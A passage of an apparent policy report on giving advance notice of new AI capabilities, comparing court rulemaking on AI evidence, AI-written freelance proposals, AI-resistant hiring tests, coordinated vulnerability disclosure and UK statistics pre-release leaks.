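A few public commenters thought the rule premature because there was no problem yet to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association in effect argued that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's phrase "machine-generated" evidence covered too much. Others wanted to require the side offering AI evidence to tell its opponent beforehand, and some wanted courts to refuse any AI output that came without an expert.

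This last group feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, disagreed. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she wrote that "the status quo already allows this", so the rule could only tighten the requirements. She seems to be right about the text, since a party can already offer such output without meeting the Rule 702 test. But a party might still read a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to try it.

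The committee's new draft partly addressed the critics' objections. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, normally requires an expert to explain how the system reached its result, and requires a party to give its opponent reasonable notice. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests of the system's error rate, only in exceptional circumstances. The committee then decided it wanted technology specialists to examine the draft at its autumn meeting. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* announced that the meeting would be in Boston.

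Therefore, no version of Rule 707 is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and Bellin describes the federal proposal as not having survived public comment. The committee, however, says it has kept the revised text and has not yet decided whether courts need it.

### How long a rule takes

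When the committee held back the draft in May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. New federal rules normally take effect on 1 December, so the earliest date would be December 2029, five years after the proposal appeared and seven after ChatGPT's release.

Even rules less difficult than Rule 707 take years to change. In June 2025 the Standing Committee also approved for comment a modest change to Rule 609, which governs when a lawyer can use a witness's past convictions. Only one of the fifteen comments was critical. The evidence committee endorsed the change in May 2026, but it still needs approval from the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' governing body) and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to object. On the usual calendar it would take effect in December 2027, about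 two and a half years after the vote to publish it. Ninety days' notice from an AI developer would cover about a tenth of that time.

To shorten the wait for a rule on deepfakes, the committee has drafted one, 901(c), that it could keep in reserve. A party that calls a recording fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine, which is a higher standard than courts usually apply to authenticity. Furman's report explains that technology moves quickly and "the rule-making process is slow", so the committee wants a text that would be ready "without delay".

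This would save drafting time but would not shorten the comment period or the approvals that follow. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor whose deepfake proposal the committee had rejected, estimated in 2024 that judges would wait at least three to five years for new tools, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, and her estimate has held so far.

The committee's reason for waiting matters more for advance notice than the calendar does. It decided against acting on deepfakes for now because courts had reported so few of them. Waiting for cases is sensible when rules last for decades, since a rule written early can easily miss its target, as the trouble over the phrase "machine-generated" shows. But a committee that waits for cases can't do much with a forecast, however early it arrives. A developer's notice might have prompted the committee to start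 drafting sooner, but it is very unlikely to have prompted a vote.

### What courts can do within weeks

Judges can do a good deal without new rules. The law firm Baker Botts described in June 2026 how one federal district uses directives in individual cases, checks and sanctions. A judge can order lawyers to confirm that they have looked up every authority, and can ask both sides at the start of a case whether they expect to offer AI output. Court staff can add a sentence about invented citations to the forms that people without lawyers fill in. They can also run filings through a reference checker such as Charlotin's, built from his database.

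Existing rules of evidence also help courts deal with fakes. Judges can exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to forge a text message if nothing ties it to the case. They can also stop a lawyer from telling a jury, without any basis, that a video is fake. In one New York case, a court threw out a judgment after the defence had made such a claim.

The Canadian Judicial Council took a similar route in 2026 by publishing guidance on deepfakes for judges. Lee explains that the guidance shows how existing principles apply when convincing fakes are easy to make, but is not binding and makes no new law. Binding rules change more slowly in Canada as well, although Ontario's changes may be close. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province expected the text of its civil rules on AI evidence and deepfakes in November. Some American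 states can also act faster than the federal system. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

Notice could have helped with these smaller measures. The natural recipient in the federal system would have been the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and training agency, which also ran the survey of judges on deepfakes. It could have sent every federal judge a page on invented citations before *Mata* reached a courtroom. The evidence committee would be poorly suited to confidential notice because it meets in public and posts its papers online. But the Justice Department and the federal public defenders both have seats on it, and telling only one of them about a new way to fake evidence would be seriously unfair in a system that depends on two sides arguing on equal terms.

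### Cover letters on a freelance platform

On Freelancer.com, one of the largest online marketplaces for short jobs, employers post tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the company's internal records to study how those proposals changed after ChatGPT's release. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

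Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal on nine points. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's marks matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks matched each other. Galdin and Silbert also measured effort by the time between a worker opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

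In that period employers paid attention to tailoring. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

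By 2024 the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, more effort was associated with lower scores. A high score no longer predicted that the job would go well.

To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal, so employers can treat a good one as a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the bids and effort in the data. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so employers could go only by price and visible facts such as a worker's reputation.

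In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. The result depends on the fact that able workers in this market also tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win jobs by charging less. Reputation and other visible information did little to help them, since it explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

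The simulation removes all the value of proposals, but in the 2024 data some of it survived, so the real losses by then were probably smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform and also found that cover letters had become less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in wages or in the rate at which employers and workers matched. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because those averages could stay steady while weaker workers replaced stronger ones, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

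### More applications, and AI in interviews

The number of applications for each job on Freelancer.com rose from about 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. AI may not explain all of this increase. About 46% more workers applied in the later period, and each sent about 23% more applications, so the growth in applicants accounts for more of the rise than the growth in applications per worker. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 17 applications for a job, up from 12. They did not seriously consider the other 45 or so, and a worker's chance of winning with any one application fell by more than half. Cui, Dias and Ye expect that AI could raise the volume much further in job markets with fewer limits on applying.

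Freelancer.com's most visible response was to give paying members an AI tool that writes a proposal with one click, launched on 18 April 2023, 139 days after ChatGPT's release. Workers could edit the result, and employers could not see who had used the tool. The average quality of proposals rose sharply that month. Before ChatGPT, a clearly better proposal had raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink when ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10% after the tool's launch.

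Freelancer.com sells memberships to workers, and a worker whose rivals use AI has good reason to pay for AI too, so early notice might have led the platform to launch its writing tool even sooner. Skilled freelancers lost the most, and a warning to the company would have reached them only if the company passed it on.

The platform could also have used the time to protect them fairly cheaply. It knew which proposals its own tool had written and could have labelled them. It also knew how long each worker had spent on an application, which still predicted a good result after ChatGPT's release, and could have shown this to employers. Workers would soon have learned to leave the page open to inflate their times, so the measure would not have stayed useful for long. Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening technology, or short trial hires that let an employer see the work.

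Employers have run into a similar problem in interviews. Elicit, which makes AI research software, reports in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that some candidates used AI live to answer screening questions and others used AI filters to change their appearance on video calls. Coding tools could solve most of the tasks in the company's two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Elicit wrote a new take-home test, and then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which solved it more or less on the first attempt.

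### Anthropic's own hiring test

Anthropic had the same trouble with the same model, but found out before the release. Tristan Hume, who helps lead the team that makes Anthropic's software run faster, describes what happened in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test after a call for applicants in November 2023 brought in more people than the company could interview. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip, and could use AI. More than 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers.

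The first version of the test lasted from early 2024 until about May 2025. By then, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already on sale. Hume then tried a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the time limit.

He repaired the test by letting the new model, Opus 4, work on the problem and starting version 2 where it began to struggle. He also added features to the simulated chip and cut the time from four hours to two, mainly because the longer test was hard to schedule. Version 2 worked for several months.

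A pre-release copy of Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there, as most people did, having concluded that it could not improve its score. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Colleagues suggested banning AI, or passing only candidates who did much better than Claude did on its own. Hume rejected a ban partly because Anthropic could not enforce it and partly because its engineers use AI at work. He doubted the higher bar because Claude worked so fast that candidates might do best just to watch it.

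He never gave his next attempt to a candidate. With Claude's help, he took less than a day to build a harder problem from one of the trickiest pieces of work he had done at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 found a way round it that he hadn't thought of. After he closed that route, the model seemed stuck, but it solved the problem when he gave it more time to think. Engineers everywhere have struggled with similar tasks, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

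Hume finally gave up on making the test realistic. The new test consists of puzzles in a tiny, awkward programming language, modelled on a series of video games, and Opus 4.5 failed the one puzzle he tried it on. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work. Hume regretted losing a test that resembled the job, and he didn't know how long the new one would remain useful. He was writing in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

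Hume had as much notice as anyone could. He worked for the developer, could run each model before its release, and knew the subject well enough to write a new test himself. Early access let him replace a test before candidates could use the newest model to pass it, and check the replacement against that model, but the replacement did not last. Elicit learned about Opus 4.5 at its public release, probably only weeks after Hume. An employer that can try a new model on its own test on release day gets much of the same benefit, if it has someone who can write another test.

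Freelance platforms could use notice in a similar way. There are few of them, they control their own software, and Freelancer.com took less than five months to build and launch a product around language models. A developer would have to tell Freelancer.com and its competitor Upwork at the same time to avoid giving either a head start in selling AI tools to workers. It would also have to notify them again before each important release, since Anthropic replaced its test twice between the first proposal for Rule 707 and the end of the public comment period.

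## Software flaws: warning those who can fix them

In computer security, people who find a flaw routinely warn those who can fix it before telling the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

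The alternatives are to tell everyone at once or to tell nobody. Publishing a flaw immediately lets attackers use it before anyone has repaired it. Keeping it secret permanently leaves users exposed to attackers who find it themselves, and gives the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the program) little reason to fix it. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* reports that earlier research at Carnegie Mellon found neither extreme is best for society.

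### From discovery to installation

A simple case, with one researcher and one vendor, runs like this:

1. A researcher discovers a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach.
3. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix while both sides plan the announcement.
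5. The vendor releases the fix, and one or both sides publish a description of the flaw.
6. Users install the fix.

Publishing a software flaw can leave users worse off until they install the fix, because attackers now know where to look. CERT/CC therefore treats a case as finished only when most users have the fix.

In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told a US Senate committee on CERT/CC's behalf that cases like this were largely a solved problem, but that cases involving many vendors were not. Most products contain components from other companies. When a shared component has a flaw, its maker can write the fix, but every company that uses the component has to build the fix into its own product.

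Manion set out the order in which these parties should be warned. Vendors that can write the original fix come first, followed by vendors that build on their work. In rare cases, the warning then goes to large service providers, companies that keep the internet running, and bodies that protect power grids and other critical infrastructure.

A hospital or bank normally learns of a flaw in software it uses when the public does, and by then it has a fix to install. In computer security, most advance notice goes to the people who can repair a flaw, and very little goes to the institutions it would harm. Schools and courts are more like the hospital, because a new AI system could affect them but they can't fix it themselves.

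### Why researchers set deadlines

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, allows 90 days. It last updated its rules in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix, so users have time to install it |
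| The vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline | Day 120 at the latest |
| No fix is likely by then | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | The deadline is 7 days instead of 90 |

For more than a decade, the team's researchers had let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor that believes only it and the researcher know about a flaw may see no harm in taking its time, but attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws. A fixed date gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

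Vendors mostly meet Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% in the 14-day grace period. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These figures come from Project Zero, which designed the policy. There is no control group of vendors without deadlines, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Project Zero also admits that some vendors have handled its reports before those without deadlines, so other researchers' findings may have waited longer.

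One objection to publishing unrepaired flaws is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that an attacker usually needs several flaws and a lot of further work to turn one of its reports into a real attack, and that anyone capable of that work could find other flaws to use. It also says that it has published only 95 out of 2,131 flaws unrepaired over the team's lifetime. Its first argument depends on attacks being difficult to build, so it is probably weaker now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview can do part of the work.

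Google rarely extends the deadline. It had done so in ten of about 2,100 cases, and the longest extension was for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it tells the public about a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. It names the vendor and the product, and gives the date of the report and the 90-day deadline. It withholds the technical details, any demonstration code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to look for flaws, joined the trial.

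Project Zero makes early announcements because of a delay that the 90-day deadline does not address (Willis, 2025). When a chip maker repairs the software that runs its chip, a phone company that uses the chip still has to add the repair to its own phones. Until it does, its customers have no update to install. With an early announcement, the phone company knows to expect a fix and can ask the chip maker about it.

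Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publishes the trial's results. On 3 November 2026 it listed 57 of the year's reports as closed. Half took 42 days or less, and only three took more than 90. The page also has a column for the date when the fix first reached a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57. The trial has produced good information on how quickly vendors write fixes, but little on the delay that Willis wanted to shorten, which is the time those fixes take to reach people.

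Six more flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of them were in Google's own Pixel phones or its Android system, and two of those dated from 17 March. Publishing this list embarrasses Google, which pays for it, and that is some evidence that the company applies the rules evenly.

Willis argued that the announcements would not help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. He accepted that they would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, because only the vendor can act in those cases. His argument about attackers is convincing for a single entry that names a large product. It is less convincing for a list showing more than a dozen open reports about the code Apple uses to read image files, which might help an attacker with a good AI model decide where to start.

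For an AI developer, the trial is an example of the least detailed kind of advance notice, which discloses only that something is coming. Project Zero keeps the details secret but announces this fact to everyone at the same time, so it favours nobody and the fact needs no embargo.

### The chance of a leak

CERT/CC uses simple arithmetic to explain why it is hard to warn many parties in secret. If *n* parties know the secret and each leaks it with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* works this out for *p* = 0.001.

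| Parties who know | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaw in Log4j, a free component that a very large number of programs use to keep records, and was fairly sure it had missed some. If all of them had needed to keep a secret, the same formula would put the chance of a leak at 81%. Lowering that to 10% would have required each vendor to be about one-sixteenth as likely to leak.

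The formula is exact only if the parties leak independently. Real leaks often have common causes, such as a journalist who calls everyone on the list. In that case the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same *p*, though several parties may leak at once.

The formula also treats every party as equally reliable. CERT/CC warns that a longer list is likely to include people who have never handled embargoed information or who have other priorities, so *p* tends to rise with *n*. Each company on the list may also have dozens of employees working on the case.

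CERT/CC chose a leak rate of one in a thousand as an example, and nobody has measured the real rate. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. That suggests the real rate is low, although most of those cases probably involved few parties and some leaks go undetected.

The formula can be extended to include time. If each party has one chance in a thousand of leaking per month, then 100 parties have a 10% chance of a leak over one month and a 45% chance over six. Halving the length of the embargo reduces the risk of a leak as much as halving the list. CERT/CC considers a short embargo the more reliable protection, because a coordinator who wants every affected product repaired often cannot shorten the list. The embargo still has to be long enough for the vendor to test its fix.

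A coordinator can also stagger the warnings, first telling the vendors who write the original fix and then telling everyone else closer to publication, so that each extra party has less time to leak the information.

It is less clear whether a coordinator should warn service providers early. CERT/CC says early notice can help if providers can protect their customers before a fix exists. But it also asks how a coordinator would choose to tell one provider and not its competitor, and it gives no answer. Once it becomes too complicated to track who knows about a flaw, CERT/CC thinks a leak is practically certain and the coordinator might as well publish.

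Google's Project Zero refuses by default when organisations affected by a flaw ask to see its reports, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It also withholds its reports from the rest of Google, unless the flaw is in Google's own software.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the design of processors, the chips that run nearly every computer. They could allow one program to read another's data, such as passwords, and were especially worrying for companies that rent out space on shared machines. Arm, which designs the processors in most mobile phones, learned of the flaws from Project Zero on 1 June 2017. Intel and AMD, which make the processors in most other computers, also learned of them that month.

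Under its usual 90-day deadline, Project Zero would have published at the end of August. The companies needed much longer, because the repair required changes to both the processors' built-in code and operating systems such as Windows, and they settled on 9 January 2018 for publication. The group that knew about the problem therefore grew beyond the chip makers to include companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, whose software also had to change.

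Arm told some customers much sooner than others, as Kim (2018) explained to the same Senate committee in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*. Companies that design their own chips using Arm's technology heard within ten days, because only they could work out whether their designs had the flaw. Companies that manufacture Arm's finished designs heard in January 2018, since Arm expected to supply them with a fix and saw no need for them to develop one.

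The US government got almost no advance notice of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. John Thune, the committee's chairman, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before the flaws became public, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security team that warned federal agencies and companies about such threats, learned of them from the news. Senator Bill Nelson told Bay News 9 (2018) that it was "totally unacceptable" for Chinese customers to have heard before the government did.

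The embargo ended six days early, on 3 January 2018. Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, so anyone could see them making large, unexplained changes, and outsiders began to guess the reason. Manion dates the first public information to November 2017 and thought a case of this size was unlikely to survive a long embargo. When press reports appeared at the start of January, the companies decided to publish. An embargo can end this way without anyone breaking a promise, since Project Zero regards a public repair as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw.

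Intel defended its silence in a letter to Congress in February 2018. It said that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had not informed US-CERT because there was no sign that anybody had exploited the flaws.

This fairly describes ordinary practice, and US-CERT could not have fixed the processor flaws. But Manion pointed out that the people who protect critical infrastructure need to have accurate advice ready when the news breaks. Instead, many organisations were surprised and spent considerable effort working out what the flaws meant, possibly at the expense of more urgent problems. He thought the vendors had been reasonably successful overall but had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

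Telling governments would have required the vendors to choose which ones to tell and to trust them to use the information only for defence. Microsoft already had a programme that warned some governments five days before planned publication. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, so that warning would have come a day after they were public.

Even the companies with seven months' notice released some faulty fixes. Intel's updates made some machines unstable, a Microsoft update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting, and an early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed the difficulty of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. A longer embargo might have helped with testing, but it would have been more likely to leak.

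The industry changed its practice quickly. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm gave the affected manufacturers about a month's notice before publication and sent its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security.

### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Microsoft gives advance notice even to companies that cannot repair its software. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), started in 2008, it describes flaws to makers of security products shortly before releasing its monthly fixes. These companies write rules that let their products recognise and block attacks, protecting customers who have not yet installed the fixes. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, may not sell tools for breaking into systems, and must report afterwards on the protections they built.

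The programme had leaked before 2025. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had disclosed confidential data, and Microsoft expelled it. TechCentral (2021) reported in April that Microsoft might change what it shared with at least some of the programme's 81 members, following a suspected leak that preceded attacks on thousands of Exchange email customers.

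The 2025 case involved the version of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that organisations run on their own servers. Hackers broke into more than a hundred of these servers, including some at American government agencies, universities and energy companies.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates a SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest |
| 24 June | Microsoft's first notice to MAPP members |
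| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the earliest known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a fix, which attackers later get round |
| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to plant ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns the public of active attacks |
| 25 July | Bloomberg reports that Microsoft is investigating a possible leak |
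| 20 August | Microsoft confirms that it has cut what some members receive |

The order of events is well established. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro gave the dates of the notices, and Reuters reported the same ones. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July, and the security company Check Point also traced attempts back to that day. Microsoft attributes them to two hacking groups that work for the Chinese state and a third based in China. China's government denied involvement.

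The leak is only suspected. Childs told Reuters the "likeliest scenario" was that a member had used Microsoft's information to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. He based this on the timing. Attackers often study a new fix to learn what it repairs, but they could not have done so on 7 July because the fix came out the next day. The first two notices had gone out 13 and 4 days before 7 July.

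The timing also fits other explanations. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves, since the contest in May had shown that SharePoint had a flaw worth exploiting. ProPublica discovered that a team of Microsoft engineers in China had maintained the software for years, though it found no evidence that they had any part in the attacks. Most of the damage seems to have come in the second half of July, when any competent attacker could have used the fix to work out how to exploit the flaws.

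Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) relied on unnamed sources to report the investigation. Microsoft said at the time only that it would review the incident as part of its standard process. In August it declined to describe the investigation's status, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

Some commentators claimed more than this evidence supports. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, took Microsoft's cut as apparent confirmation that China was passing the warnings to its hackers. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* concluded that the company had "evidently" found leaks. But Microsoft would have had good reason to make the cut even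 if it only thought a leak was possible.

Microsoft's rule is consistent with either. It covers members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, a spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). China has such a law, so a company that obeys it may have to pass on what it learns under embargo. Microsoft's confidentiality agreement can't prevent this, even if the company's staff are trustworthy.

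Microsoft kept these companies in the programme but gives them less information, and later. They no longer receive "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates an attack. Defenders can use this code to test a product, but it would also give an attacker a head start. By July 2026, Microsoft was giving these companies a general description six hours before each monthly release. Other members get 24 hours' notice, or five days' if they have a good record. Microsoft's list of members in June 2026 still included Alibaba and Baidu.

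Six hours and a general description give the restricted companies little to work with when they build protections, so their customers are probably less safe on the day of a release than they used to be. Many of those customers are Chinese businesses that run Microsoft's software. Microsoft has accepted that risk to reduce the chance of a serious leak.

CERT/CC's arithmetic helps to judge that bargain. With about 80 members and a notice every month, Microsoft would have sent some 16,000 notices between 2008 and mid-2025. One confirmed leak and two suspected ones make about one leak for every 5,000 notices. This figure is crude because membership has varied and some leaks may have gone unnoticed. If it is roughly right, the members have been more reliable than CERT/CC assumes in its example, but Microsoft should still expect a leak every five or six years because it takes the same risk every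 month.

### Conditions for a useful warning

Researchers can give a useful private warning when they know exactly what the flaw is, because the vendor can then check the report within days, as Arm did. A school superintendent who received a letter in 2022 forecasting what chatbots would soon be able to do could not have checked it in the same way.

Advance warning also requires someone who can repair the flaw, and the researcher has to know who that is. A coordinator can fill gaps in the researcher's list of people to notify, but the Log4j case shows how long that list can get. Anthropic ran into a related limit with Mythos, which found flaws faster than software maintainers could repair them.

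A fix has to be possible within the lead time. Software updates reduced the danger from Meltdown and Spectre, but fully repairing most of the flaws required newly designed processors. Manion advised operators of industrial control systems not to install the updates without significant testing.

Finally, the secrecy needs an end date. Without one, vendors often took more than six months to fix a flaw, and each extra month makes a leak more likely.

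The method can work outside software when all four conditions hold. Researchers who found that AI-designed proteins could get past the safety checks of DNA synthesis companies followed similar steps, because they knew whose screening software needed repair. ChatGPT's effect on homework met almost none of the conditions. Nobody could have issued a fix for the take-home essay, and there was no coordinator to reach the thousands of school districts that might have changed their own rules.

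An AI developer can delay with less risk than a vendor with a faulty product. The vendor's flaw is already in its software, and an attacker could find it at any time during the embargo. An unreleased AI system can do the public little harm, so its developer can wait until the recipients are ready, unless the system leaks or a competitor is about to release something similar.

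## Economic statistics shown early to officials

Leaks of economic statistics leave better evidence than leaks of software flaws, which are hard to count because attackers rarely reveal how they learned of a flaw. Someone who sees an inflation figure early can make money by trading on it, and the trades move prices that exchanges record second by second. Until 2017, Britain's statistical office routinely gave ministers and officials its figures a day before publication. Economists have since compared how markets behaved before and after it stopped.

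### Why ministers saw the figures first

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes Britain's official figures on prices, output and employment. A 2008 order set the rules for "pre-release access", which let eligible people see the final figures and any commentary, typically 24 hours before publication. According to PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics*, about 100 people had this access, including the prime minister, ministers, policy officials and press officers. It was meant to give their teams time to prepare statements and briefings.

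A minister who has to answer questions about unemployment minutes after the figures are published will probably answer them better with a day to study the figures beforehand. But unlike a software company that learns of a flaw, these recipients had nothing to repair, so the main loss without early access would have been a less polished statement.

The number of people who saw the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) early also grew, from 10 or 11 between 2006 and 2009 to 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and around 50 by 2015. If each recipient had one chance in a thousand of leaking each monthly release, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 12% with 11 recipients and 45% with 50, by CERT/CC's formula.

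The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, had been asking for tighter rules since 2010. In December 2016 John Pullinger, the National Statistician, told its board that early access was spreading and damaging trust in the figures. He cut the number of recipients and shortened their access from 1 March 2017, but soon decided this had not worked. In *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017*, he announced that early access to ONS figures would end on 1 July. He judged that the harm to public trust outweighed the benefit. He mentioned a letter to The Times from 114 academics and other experts, but not trading.

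Sir David Norgrove, the authority's chairman, agreed the same day. In a letter to John Pullinger dated 15 June 2017 (Norgrove, 2017), he restated the authority's view that ministers should not see statistics before Parliament and the public do.

The ONS still allows exceptions and publishes details of each. For example, a few people at the Bank of England have seen inflation and employment figures early when publication was due just before a decision on interest rates. The change did not cover the whole government. DfE's *Pre-release access list* (2017) shows that on 27 July 2017 education ministers and officials could still see their department's teacher-training figures up to 24 hours before release.

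### Prices that moved before publication

Early in 2017 the Wall Street Journal asked Alexander Kurov, a finance professor at West Virginia University, to look for signs of leaks. He examined 207 releases of British inflation, industrial production and labour market figures. Business Recorder reported that government bond futures (contracts to buy or sell bonds at a later date) had moved in the right direction before the releases 59.5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 1% of the time. Kurov found no such pattern before Swedish releases, according to Better Economics' *Good news* (2017).

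Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, then tested whether the pattern disappeared along with early access. They used the price of the pound against the dollar on a futures market from 2012 to 2019, around ten regular British releases. Markets respond to news they did not expect, so for each release they calculated the surprise:

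*S* = (*A* − *E*) / *σ*

Here *A* is the published figure, *E* is the median forecast of professional forecasters, and *σ* is the standard deviation of past surprises. They then estimated how far the pound moved in the direction of the surprise from 90 minutes before publication to five minutes after. The movement before publication is the "drift", which shows that some traders either knew the figure or had predicted it better than the forecasters.

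Four ONS releases moved the pound: retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and GDP. Before July 2017, the pound drifted significantly ahead of all of these except GDP. The drift became clear about 30 minutes before publication and made up 42% of the total movement on average. When retail sales beat forecasts by one standard deviation, the pound rose by about 0.22%, nearly half of that before publication. Two private business surveys that officials did not see in advance also moved the pound, but only after publication.

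After the ONS stopped giving officials early access to its statistics, the pound's drift before releases shrank by about 94%, and its reaction at publication grew by 32%. The figures moved the pound about as much as before, but most of the movement now came at publication, when everyone could trade on them.

This is probably the best evidence on the harm done by selective notice, because the figures and the forecasters stayed much the same while the list of recipients changed. Better forecasting would not explain why the drift faded when the ONS changed its rule. The Brexit referendum does not seem to explain it either, since the drift did not change significantly in the year between the vote and the new rule. Still, the 94% is a rough figure, because the later period contains only 30 releases of each kind. Nobody has identified the traders or the people who might have tipped them off, and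 the Wall Street Journal's article may also have deterred some leakers before July.

About 50 people saw GDP figures early, yet market prices did not drift before their release. Prices did drift before the release of retail sales figures, which 41 people saw early. The number of recipients evidently matters less than whether any of them is willing to leak the figures.

### Leaks or good forecasts?

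The evidence from American statistics is more mixed. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017) applied a similar method to 30 announcements between January 2008 and March 2014, using share and government bond futures. Twenty of the announcements moved prices. Prices drifted before nine of those, again starting about half an hour before release, and this drift accounted for about 40% of the total movement.

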